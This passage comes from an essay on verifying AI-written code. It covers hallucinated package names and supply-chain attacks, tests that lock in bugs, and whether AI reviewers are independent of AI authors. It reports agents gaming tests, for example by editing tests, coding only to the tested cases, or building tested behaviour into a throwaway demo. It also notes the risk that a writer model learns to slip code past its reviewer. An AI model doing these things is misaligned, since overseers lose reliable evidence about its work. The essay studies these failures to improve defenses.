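The best-known measurement of how often models invent package names comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who presented it at the 2025 USENIX Security conference. It covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that commercial models in that study invented 5.2 percent of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7 percent, and that together they produced more than 205,000 different invented names.

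Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026. The models invented 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, was not much worse than the others, unlike earlier open models. The best commercial model of 2024 had already reached 3.6 percent, so the best models have improved little since then.

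All five models invented the same 104 package names. The registries block some of these, but an attacker who registered one of the others could reach users of several AI companies at once. Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, and one of those packages is known to have carried malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

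These figures probably understate the danger in one respect, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model suggested it. A name that an attacker had already registered would usually count as real. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the names they invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. That share may not apply to the agents that large companies use, because the models tested were weaker and some prompts were deliberate bait.

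The models in Churilov's experiment only answered questions. A coding agent can try to install a package it names and choose another if the installation fails, so it may leave fewer invented names in the finished code. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent has no obvious reason to check the package.

Packages that do exist can also cause trouble. A model learns from code written before its training ended, so it may suggest a version that has since turned out to be vulnerable. The PDF package may be sound, but it comes with a dozen others whose maintainers nobody at the shop has heard of. An attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can publish malicious code under a package's genuine name. Resilient Cyber describes how a worm (a self-spreading program) hit TanStack, a set of npm packages for building websites, and compromised 84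 package files across 42 packages in six minutes.

Programmers were adding packages carelessly long before AI agents existed. But an agent can add a package in the middle of a long task, and the developer may see only a new line in a configuration file.

### Reliance on settings, services and data formats

Some hidden dependencies are assumptions about the environment in which the code runs. An AI-written invoice page, for example, may depend on the server's clock being set to local time, the tax service responding quickly, or dates arriving in day-month order. If those conditions hold where the agent works, the page will work there too, and the pull request may not mention them.

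Liu and colleagues give an example of code that relies on an outside service. In December 2024, the agent Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the other server didn't respond. The code was still in the project's latest version when the researchers checked. In the archive-import task, Kimi K3 relied on a library's default setting that turned out to be dangerous.

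A leak involving Claude Code came from the packaging configuration, which determines what goes into the version that users download. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), no line of application code was wrong, so a reviewer who read only that code would have missed the problem.

### What the controls catch and miss

Static scanning, the most common control, works well for flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as a password in the code or a database command built from whatever a user typed. A related scanner compares a project's packages with public lists of known vulnerabilities, which catches many outdated versions. But neither can detect a rule that nobody wrote down, such as that an invoice belongs to one customer, and the package scanner can't match a malicious package to a list before someone has reported it. Scanners also raise false alarms.

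Pinning means recording the exact version of every package, usually in a lock file that also covers the packages brought in by other packages. The build then installs only those versions. If the shop had pinned a clean version of a TanStack package before the worm attack, its builds would have kept using that version. Pinning doesn't help if the version was already malicious when the agent chose it, and a company that never updates its pinned versions will slowly accumulate known vulnerabilities. An agent that can edit the lock file can also change the pins. This matters because Mawer found that one of Anthropic's starter policies let almost all changes to outside packages merge without a second person.

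An approved list is the strongest defense against invented package names. The company runs its own registry, which serves only vetted packages, and agents can't download from anywhere else. An invented name then produces an error even if an attacker has registered it. The list offers less protection when an attacker takes over a package that is already on it, especially if the company approves names instead of particular versions. It also takes work to maintain. An agent that can't get a package may write its own version, and a homemade PDF generator could easily have more flaws than a popular one.

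With a waiting period, the company refuses any version that is less than, say, a week old. This gives security researchers time to find malware before it reaches the company. It would have kept out the versions that the worm published, if somebody had noticed them within the week. It would not stop an attacker who registers an invented name and waits, because after a few months the package is no longer new. Urgent security fixes are also new versions, so the company needs a quick way to make exceptions for them. The method also depends on somebody examining new packages during the wait.

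A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a release. It doesn't block anything, but when researchers announce a vulnerability in a package, the shop can look up within minutes which releases use it, if any, where an engineer without the list might search for days. The list's usefulness depends on how many layers of dependencies it covers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep one that covers at least the top-level components. For the invoice button, that would include the PDF package but not necessarily the dozen packages it depends on. A list made from the finished program is usually more reliable than one made from the agent's description of what it added.

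These controls deal mainly with code and packages, so they would miss most of the invoice page's assumptions about clocks, tax services and date formats. The shop could require the agent to list in the pull request every setting the change reads, every service it contacts and every data format it expects. The shop could then run the change in an environment that blocks connections to unlisted services. This would expose an unlisted tax service right away, but not a date with the day and month in the wrong order.

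## Whether passing tests show that the code does what was asked

A test could catch the invoice page's swapped day and month only if whoever wrote the test knew which order the shop uses. Every test runs the code on some input and compares the result with an expected answer, and the source of that answer is called the test oracle. Sometimes a good oracle is easy to find, since anyone can see whether a list of names is in alphabetical order. But nobody can tell from the code alone what the shop should charge for delivery. Somebody has to look that up in a written rule, work it out from an older system, or ask the person who wanted the feature. Testers call the difficulty of finding a good oracle the oracle problem.

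Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that the code matches its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the need behind the specification. The invoice button with today's prices would pass verification against the agent's reading of the ticket but fail validation, and tests based on that reading would not catch the mistake.

### The £50 order

Suppose a shop's rule is "orders of £50 or more ship free". An AI agent writes the condition `total > 50`, which is wrong only for orders of exactly £50. It then derives three tests from its own code.

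| Order total | Expected answer in the agent's test | Correct answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| £49 | Customer pays for shipping | Customer pays for shipping |
| £50 | Customer pays for shipping | Ships free |
| £51 | Ships free | Ships free |

All three tests pass. They reach full coverage, meaning they run every line of the code and take both branches of the condition.

Mutation testing is supposed to be stricter. A tool makes one small change to the code, runs the tests on the altered version (a mutant), and repeats this for many changes. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Here, changing 50 to 49 makes the £50 test fail, changing 50 to 51 makes the £51 test fail, changing `>` to `<` makes the £49 and £51 tests fail, and changing `>` to `>=` makes the £50 test fail. The tests kill all four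 mutants, so the score is 100 percent.

But `>=` is the correct code. The tool happened to write the right program, and the agent's tests got a point for rejecting it. A single test written from the rule, one that required free shipping on a £50 order, would have failed and exposed the mistake.

Robert C. Martin relied on mutation testing when he stopped reading his agents' code. A high mutation score means that the tests will probably detect later changes to what the code does, but it can't show whether the code was right to begin with. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports a strong correlation between mutation scores and the number of bugs the tests find, but models wrote those tests from correct code, so copying the code's behavior did no harm.

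### What AI-written tests capture

How much the £50 example matters depends on how often agents take their expected answers from the code instead of the request. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing the code changes the tests. They collected faulty solutions that five models had written to short programming tasks, kept the faults that were hardest to detect, and asked the models for tests. The tests detected about 14 percent of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25 percent when it started a fresh conversation and saw only the task description.

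Showing a model both the description and the code was nearly as bad as showing it the code alone, with a difference of 1.9 percentage points. Once the code is visible, the models seem to make little use of the description. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help. Some prompts produced far more tests, but those tests still found fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Even deliberately vague descriptions gave better results than seeing the code. Average line coverage was about 95 to 99 percent for tests written with or without the code, so a company that required 90 percent coverage would have accepted both kinds.

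These were small, cheap models working on short tasks, and stronger models may do better under both conditions. The independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults, although the researchers had picked hard ones.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 merged pull requests from three widely used Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines. Between 8 and 17 percent of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent exposed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

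In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test with that error as the expected result.

The method explains part of this result. As in existing tools of this kind, the model revised each test until the test passed on the given code or the model ran out of attempts. A test that exposes a fault fails on that code, so under this procedure it looks like a broken test. Charoosaei and colleagues kept such tests to count them, but existing tools would have thrown them away.

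The researchers also put the same faults into later versions of the three libraries. In the last version they studied, 83 to 91 percent of the tests that had locked in a fault still did so, and nearly all the rest no longer did because somebody had rewritten the faulty code. At the shop, an engineer who later corrects `>` to `>=` would see the £50 test fail. She might reasonably think she had broken something and put the mistake back.

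*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar figure, with about 3 percent of the tests written from buggy code exposing the bug. Reasoning models tended to write more tests that confirmed the bug. Showing the model the code is normal practice. Of the approaches for generating expected answers reviewed in *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75 percent include the program under test in the prompt.

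### Current agents checking their own work

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten stronger agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which could run commands and reread the request and so might be expected to avoid this problem. The agents worked through 280 series of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real Python projects. After each request, tests written by the projects' developers and hidden from the agent checked the result. The agents ran tests of some kind before 97 percent of their submissions.

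Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for all submissions. Since 59 percent of the failures followed a passing run, the failure rate for the other submissions works out to roughly 9 percent. A pass on the agent's own tests should therefore raise a reviewer's confidence in the change only from about 91 percent to about 92. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that the agents test what they wrote instead of what was requested.

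Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. In a third of the cases, an AI judge initially flagged the hidden test as possibly broken, ambiguous or stricter than the request.

*FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents develop features over several stages, found that passing self-written tests was a similarly weak signal on harder work. Only 52.7 percent of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests for the new behavior. If the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5 percent. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at 161 groups of attempts at the same stage, where some attempts in each group passed their own tests and others failed them. The hidden pass rate was 52.9 percent for attempts that passed their own tests and 47.9 percent for those that failed them.

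A failing self-written test may deserve more attention than a passing one. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that when an agent's check found an error, there was one about 93 percent of the time, though the agents repaired only half of the errors they correctly identified. In FeatureArc, however, nearly half of the stages with a failing self-written test passed the hidden tests. A company should probably ask why an agent submitted work with a failing test, without assuming that the code is wrong.

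### People also write tests from their own code

A developer who misread the shipping rule could easily write the same wrong £50 test. Automatic test generators recorded whatever a program did, right or wrong, long before language models existed. None of these studies gave people and agents the same faulty code to test, so they don't show that agents are worse at this than people.

Charoosaei and colleagues point out that when a developer's new test fails, she normally investigates whether the code or the test is wrong. The usual AI test generators instead change the test until it passes. A colleague who reviews the developer's pull request may also remember what the ticket said about £50, but this safeguard weakens when agents produce tests faster than anyone can read them.

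Many reviewers already seem suspicious of the tests in AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about code review in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. For AI-written changes, 55.2 percent said that their own reasoning through the critical cases was sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written changes. Respondents also put less weight on test coverage when the change was AI-written. These answers are self-reported, so they may describe how reviewers would like to work more than how they do.

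Independent tests are easier to get for an agent's code than for a developer's, and I expect this difference to matter most in practice. A developer can't forget the code she wrote this morning, so a company that wants independent tests of her work needs a second employee. With an agent, the company can start a new session that contains the ticket but none of the code, at little cost.

### What maintainers reject

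An agent doesn't write the benchmark tests, so it can't build its own mistake into them. But passing them doesn't mean that a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, would accept the change. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The changes were meant to fix bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

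Maintainers also disagree with each other, and their own judgments change over time. To account for this, METR had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR treats that rate as a perfect score, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests.

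Half is too high an estimate of how often code that passes tests doesn't work, because some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for failing to fix the reported problem or breaking something else. The agents also had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

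Newer results come from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging each change. A solution that misses any essential requirement gets zero, and the others get a weighted score. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5 percent, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.8 percent. Some requirements don't appear in the request, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. The tasks are deliberately difficult and the figures are average scores, so they don't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of these models' everyday work.

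Whether a pull request was merged is also an imperfect sign of whether its code does what was asked. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7 percent. Another 31.2 percent were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and the rest had no visible reason. Of the merged pull requests examined, 79 percent had no visible request for revisions, which could mean that the code was good or that nobody reviewed it carefully.

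### Changing the tests, or coding to them

An agent that can edit the tests can easily make them pass by changing them. If it can only read them, it can still write code that handles only the tested cases. For example, if the tests cover orders of £49, £50 and £51, it could write code that ships the £50 and £51 orders free and charges for shipping on every other order, including one for £80. StrongDM's team ran into both problems.

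*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a less obvious way that agents can pass tests without doing what was asked. Researchers asked agents for a software library and let some of them use the tests while they worked. Those agents passed by putting the tested behavior into a throwaway demo, and either left the library unused or didn't build it. Agents without the tests built less of the library than the request called for, so hiding the tests also has a drawback.

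Agents also cheated in the Vero benchmark, and they have many chances to do so in ordinary pull requests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1,500 of 4,882 agent pull requests (31 percent) modified existing tests. Most of those edits may well be legitimate, since a test has to change when the intended behavior does. So a company can't simply forbid them, but it can run the old tests from a copy that the agent can't edit and have a person review any that fail.

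In that study, about half of the pull requests that changed program code included no test changes. When those pull requests passed, they passed only tests written for earlier behavior.

### Expected answers from outside the code

One simple check is to run an agent's new tests on the old code, where at least one of them should fail. Lu and colleagues require this in FrontierCode. It catches tests that have nothing to do with the change, which seem to be common. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, for 17 of 28 merged performance fixes by agents, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. But if the shop used to charge everyone for shipping, the agent's three tests would pass this check, because the £51 test fails on the old code. The check shows that the tests respond to the change, but not whether the expected answer for £50 is right.

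Acceptance tests directly check whether the software does what the requester wanted, provided someone other than the code's author writes them before the code exists. The product manager could add three examples to the ticket, in which a £49.99 order pays for shipping and orders of £50.00 and £50.01 ship free. This would take her a couple of minutes and would expose the mistake. She might also notice that it's unclear from the ticket whether the £50 is before or after a discount. When the code passes, she knows that it gives the results she wanted in those three cases, but not whether it does in cases she didn't think of.

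An agent can write acceptance tests from the ticket too, but it tends to leave out many important ones. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents written specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete sets of tests. On average, 88 percent of the tests were valid, meaning they passed on a correct program. But the best agent's tests caught only 55 percent of the planted faults, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40 percent. The same agents could build programs that passed up to 93 percent of the reference tests, so the weak tests don't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding the specifications.

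*TDD-Agent* (2026), in which the model writes tests before code, produced better programs than the methods its developers compared it with. Many of its remaining failures came from tests that missed a defect. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that people still have to check the expected answers. The product manager can do this without knowing any code if the agent gives her a plain list of order totals and shipping charges. She would be a more independent check than a second agent, which may misread the ticket the same way the first did.

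Keeping the acceptance tests where the agent can neither read nor edit them prevents most of the cheating. A pass is then better evidence that the code works in general, because the agent couldn't tailor the code to particular cases. Cuadron and Gupta found that hidden tests can also help the agent. When it was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work after each failed request, the share of 20-request series that ended with everything working rose from 51 to 59 percent. But allowing repairs also raised the share of series in which the agent broke something that used to work, by 3 to 9 points.

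Telling the agent which tests failed did as much in one round as about three rounds of rejecting the code without explanation. But it also reveals part of the hidden tests, so a team that gives its agents detailed feedback should keep some tests back for the final decision.

Hidden tests can accept incorrect code or reject correct code. *Veritas* (2026) made 133 variations on the reference solutions to tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work on the command line. The official tests accepted 44 of them, including 10 that violated a requirement no test checked. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives examples of overly strict tests, including one that demands the exact wording of an error message and would reject an equally correct fix. Overly strict tests may be the smaller problem. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct submission in ten at random, the share of projects the agents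 completed fell by at most 2 percentage points.

Property-based tests replace individual examples with a general rule, which a tool checks on many generated inputs. The faulty code satisfies a sensible property such as "Adding an item to the basket never takes away free shipping", so testing that property would miss the fault. Testing the rule itself, "Every order of £50 or more ships free", exposes the fault only if the tool tries exactly £50. If the tool picks 1,000 random totals between £0 and £100, to the penny, the chance of that is 1 − (10,000/10,001)^1,000, or about 10 percent, so the engineer should set the tool to try values around the limit. A pass shows that the tool found no exception among the inputs it tried. A proof would cover every total, but the engineer would still need to choose the right rule to prove.

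If the shop is rewriting its checkout and the old version already applies the £50 rule correctly, it can use the old version as the oracle by running both on the same orders and listing the differences. Any order of exactly £50 will appear on the list. An empty list means that the new checkout behaves like the old one on those orders, including any mistakes the old one makes. This works well for refactoring, where behaviour isn't supposed to change. It helps less when free shipping is new, because every order above £50 will differ and somebody has to decide which differences are right, though they might still notice that the list starts at £50.01 rather than £50.

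The shop can also run last year's orders through the new code without charging anyone. Real orders include combinations that nobody thinks to invent, and probably many totals of exactly £50, because customers add small items to reach the limit. But old orders don't show what a new rule should produce, so somebody has to examine the results. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) argues for checking the whole system against facts that the code's author can't fake. The shop could do this by making a test purchase and checking that the amount that reaches its payment provider follows the rule.

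Trials like these are also the best chance to find out that the rule itself is wrong. The product manager's acceptance tests would all pass even if the code shipped a £50 garden bench free to a remote island, costing the shop £60. She would notice the problem when she saw what the rule would have cost on last year's orders.

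## Whether an AI reviewer is independent of the AI that wrote the code

The product manager can check a list of shipping charges, but at many companies the next reader of the code is another AI agent, often running on the same model as the agent that wrote it. If the first agent turned "£50 or more" into `total > 50`, a second copy of the model might make the same mistake. Or it might notice the mistake, because checking a line against a rule is a different task from writing it. The value of the second agent's approval depends on how often it catches such mistakes.

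### What has to be separate

A reviewer can be independent of the author in five ways. It can be a different model, trained by another company on partly different data. It can work in a different context, in a new session without the author's reasoning. It can use different evidence, such as the results of a test purchase. It can have a different goal, finding faults rather than finishing the task. It can have its own authority, so that the author can't rewrite its instructions, dismiss its objections or merge the code without its approval.

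A reviewer can have some of these and lack the others. Suppose the shop buys a reviewer from another AI company but shows it only the code. The model is different, but it has no access to the shop's promise of free shipping at exactly £50. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself.

Engineers of critical systems have long required the people who check their work to be similarly independent. Their main standard is IEEE 1012, whose current edition (IEEE, 2024) covers systems, software and hardware. Guides based on earlier editions name three kinds of independence, which the US state of Georgia defines in the Enterprise Program Management Office's *Why IV&V Matters*. Technical independence means none of the validators took part in the development. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organization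 and can report their findings without the developers' prior approval. Financial independence means someone outside the development organization controls their budget. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide, asks for all three "both in reality and perceptions".

Technical independence is the hardest to apply to AI. It assumes that a person from outside the project brings a different education and different habits. A fresh session of the same model also comes from outside the project, but it has the same training as the session that wrote the code. Managerial independence corresponds fairly well to authority and also helps keep the reviewer's goal separate. Financial independence is relevant even to a pull request, because AI review costs money. Anthropic put the average cost of a review by its tool at $15 to $25 and lets administrators cap the monthly total. If the team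 with the deadline sets the cap, it also decides how much review its own work gets.

None of the three definitions directly addresses evidence, so a validator could meet all three and still check the invoice page against a ticket that everyone has misread.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of all defects, and either of them can stop a change. A defect then gets through only if both miss it. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

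p² + r·p(1 − p).

If the misses were independent, the probability of a joint miss would be p². If we score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, each reviewer's score has variance p(1 − p). Multiplying this variance by the correlation gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the probability of a joint miss exceeds p².

With p = 0.2, 4 percent of defects get past both reviewers at r = 0, 12 percent at r = 0.5, and 20 percent at r = 1. At r = 0.5, the second reviewer reduces missed defects by 8 percentage points, half the 16-point reduction an independent reviewer would provide.

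The formula covers only pairs of reviewers. What a third or tenth reviewer adds depends on why the misses are correlated, and the table shows two possibilities that both give r = 0.5 for every pair. In the "shared blind spots" column, all reviewers miss the same 10 percent of defects and catch the same 40 percent, and each reviewer has the usual 20 percent chance of missing each remaining defect. In the last column, defects range smoothly from obvious to very hard to spot (the chance of missing one follows a beta distribution).

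| Reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, shared blind spots | Missed by all, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | 3.4% |

When reviewers share blind spots, those after the third add almost no benefit, but each still raises its own false alarms. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.25 would miss 8 percent, which is better than ten reviewers in that column. A company with money for more review should usually spend it on a different kind of reviewer before buying more of the same.

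The same formula applies to an author and a reviewer. The reviewer sees only the defects that the author failed to notice. If each would miss a share p of all defects, the reviewer misses p + r(1 − p) of the ones that reach it. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the reviewer misses 60 percent of them. A reviewer that catches 80 percent of bugs on a benchmark of other people's mistakes might therefore catch only 40 percent of the ones left by a copy of itself.

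### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

People assumed that separate work produces different mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers estimated the reliability of such systems by assuming that the versions would fail independently.

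*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random ones. Six programs never failed on the random tests, and the worst passed 99 percent of them.

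If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. At the significance level the researchers had chosen, 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all appeared at both universities, so the students can't simply have picked them up from the same teacher. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same errors.

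Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that such systems don't work. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had misdescribed the experiment.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. It used the original specification and produced 48 working programs, written in three languages by agents running models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle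 that passes through all three, which can be far larger. Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs, as happened in 87 of the 158 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs can always outvote it. Voting worked well against errors that only one program made but hardly helped with the error that many programs shared. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, about as often as a typical program with the shared error.

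### Shared errors in language models

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues that found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and models picked among them at random, the figure would be 33 percent. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may not go away as models improve.

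In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. In 66 percent of the pairs of solutions, the two failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The share rose to 72 percent on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as an order of exactly £50.

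The researchers also calculated that a majority vote among five solutions would raise average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain expected if the solutions failed independently. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved only about a quarter of the gain expected from independent failures. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that telling the same model to "act as a skeptical senior engineer" is unlikely to make it an independent reviewer. However, most of the twelve models are small or fairly old, and the experiment tested writing code, so it is only indirect evidence about review.

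*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models as reviewers on 150 samples of code. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. Adding a second model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 made the overall result worse, because the second model mostly found the same bugs and added false alarms of its own.

A reviewer might also see a flaw and excuse it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as models' tendency to favor their own responses when judging. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) suggests that a judge may favor code from its own model family because the style is familiar.

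Self-preference is easier to measure in code than in essays, since tests can show which programs work. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures a model's bias as the share of programs it judged correct minus the share that passed their tests. If a model approves eight of ten programs and only five pass, its bias is +0.3. Researchers can then compare a model's bias towards its own code with its bias towards other code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarizes one result of this work: the models underrated code written by people. That would make them harsh reviewers of human-written code, but it doesn't show that they review their own code too leniently.

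The most suggestive evidence comes from Dong (2026), *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. An OpenAI model reviewed each program eight times and voted at least once to block the program in 30 percent of cases. A stronger Anthropic model from the same family as Haiku blocked under 4 percent. But when Dong also counted remarks the reviewer considered minor, the Anthropic model flagged 59 percent and the OpenAI model 35 percent, so the Anthropic model noticed more problems but treated fewer of them as serious.

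This pattern could reflect leniency towards code from a related model. It could also reflect a general reluctance to block code, since the Anthropic model blocked correct code much less often too (3 percent against 16). The two models also ran with different sampling settings. Separating these explanations would require giving both reviewers code from both model families. For now, the evidence that models share errors in code is considerably stronger than the evidence that they favor code from their own family.

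### How AI review tools perform

AI companies rely heavily on these reviewers despite the overlap. When Anthropic introduced its Code Review tool in March 2026, it reported that the share of its pull requests receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16 percent to 54 percent. Engineers marked less than 1 percent of the tool's findings as incorrect. In one customer's storage software, the tool found an old bug next to the changed code. The bug was silently wiping the cache of encryption keys.

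The large increase from 16 to 54 percent probably means that many changes now get a closer look than they used to. But it measures how many changes receive comments, not how many defects are found. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 serious defects. A tool could comment sensibly on 540 of the changes whether it found 80 of the defects or only 20. Anthropic would have to know about the defects that nobody found to tell these cases apart. The 1 percent figure has a similar weakness, because an engineer who doubts a finding may ignore it without marking it.

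OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to judge a review comment. According to Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI model reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories, and about 80 percent of the reactions to its comments are positive. The company hired experienced engineers to grade the comments, but they found this difficult when the code wasn't theirs. Several times, Trębacz dismissed a comment and then found, after an hour of investigating, that the model had been right.

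Trębacz describes a tradeoff in every such tool between recall, the share of real defects it finds, and precision, the share of its comments that are right. A reviewer told to list every possible issue has high recall, but many of its comments are wrong or trivial. Limiting it to serious bugs it is sure of raises precision and lowers recall. Developers stop reading a tool that makes too many wrong or trivial comments, so companies have good reason to favor precision. That is sensible for an assistant, but a reviewer that decides whether code may merge should favor recall, because reporting no issues then counts as approval.

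Letting the reviewer read the whole repository and use tools improved its results, as did further training on the kinds of issues that people want fixed. That training also affects the reviewer's goal, because a model that learns from developers' reactions learns what they like to hear about. Trębacz worries about optimizing for what the company can measure at the expense of the worst cases. OpenAI also uses the same model to write and review code. Trębacz sees a risk that the writer could start producing code that gets past the reviewer, and says the company tests for this.

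The results look worse on public projects. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45 percent of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, and 68 percent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. In 60 percent of the abandoned pull requests that only agents had commented on, fewer than a third of the comments mentioned things like crashes, security or performance.

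Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review agents should not replace people, but a merge rate doesn't measure how good a reviewer is, because a reviewer that correctly exposed a hopeless change would lower it. People may also comment on the changes they already want, and a pull request that no person has touched may belong to a project whose maintainers are busy elsewhere. The study scored comments mainly by keywords, and the tool with the most abandoned pull requests was GitHub's security scanner. The study is better evidence that public review bots are noisy than that they miss defects.

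Researchers can count the defects a reviewer misses only if they already know where the defects are. In Dong's experiment, a single reading by the OpenAI model blocked 10.7 percent of the faulty programs. Eight readings would have blocked about 60 percent if they had been independent, but they blocked only 30 percent, along with 16 percent of the correct programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* describes a test of twelve current models on hardware code, where the result was nearly the opposite. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones.

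The defects probably explain much of the difference. A round of tests had missed all of those in Dong's study, and many were hard to detect from the specification. Of the 57 faulty programs that no reviewer from three model groups blocked, two AI raters judged that 44 failed on behavior the specification didn't define. A better model can't check code against requirements it was never given, but a clearer instruction can help. Telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56, though it may also have increased false alarms.

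### Different models, fresh sessions and running the code

Defenders of AI review can accept all of this and still argue that companies know how to lower the correlation between the writer's and the reviewer's errors. Monperrus concedes that a model may fail to notice the kind of vulnerability it tends to write, and proposes requiring several different agents to agree. Others would have the reviewer work in a fresh session or run the code.

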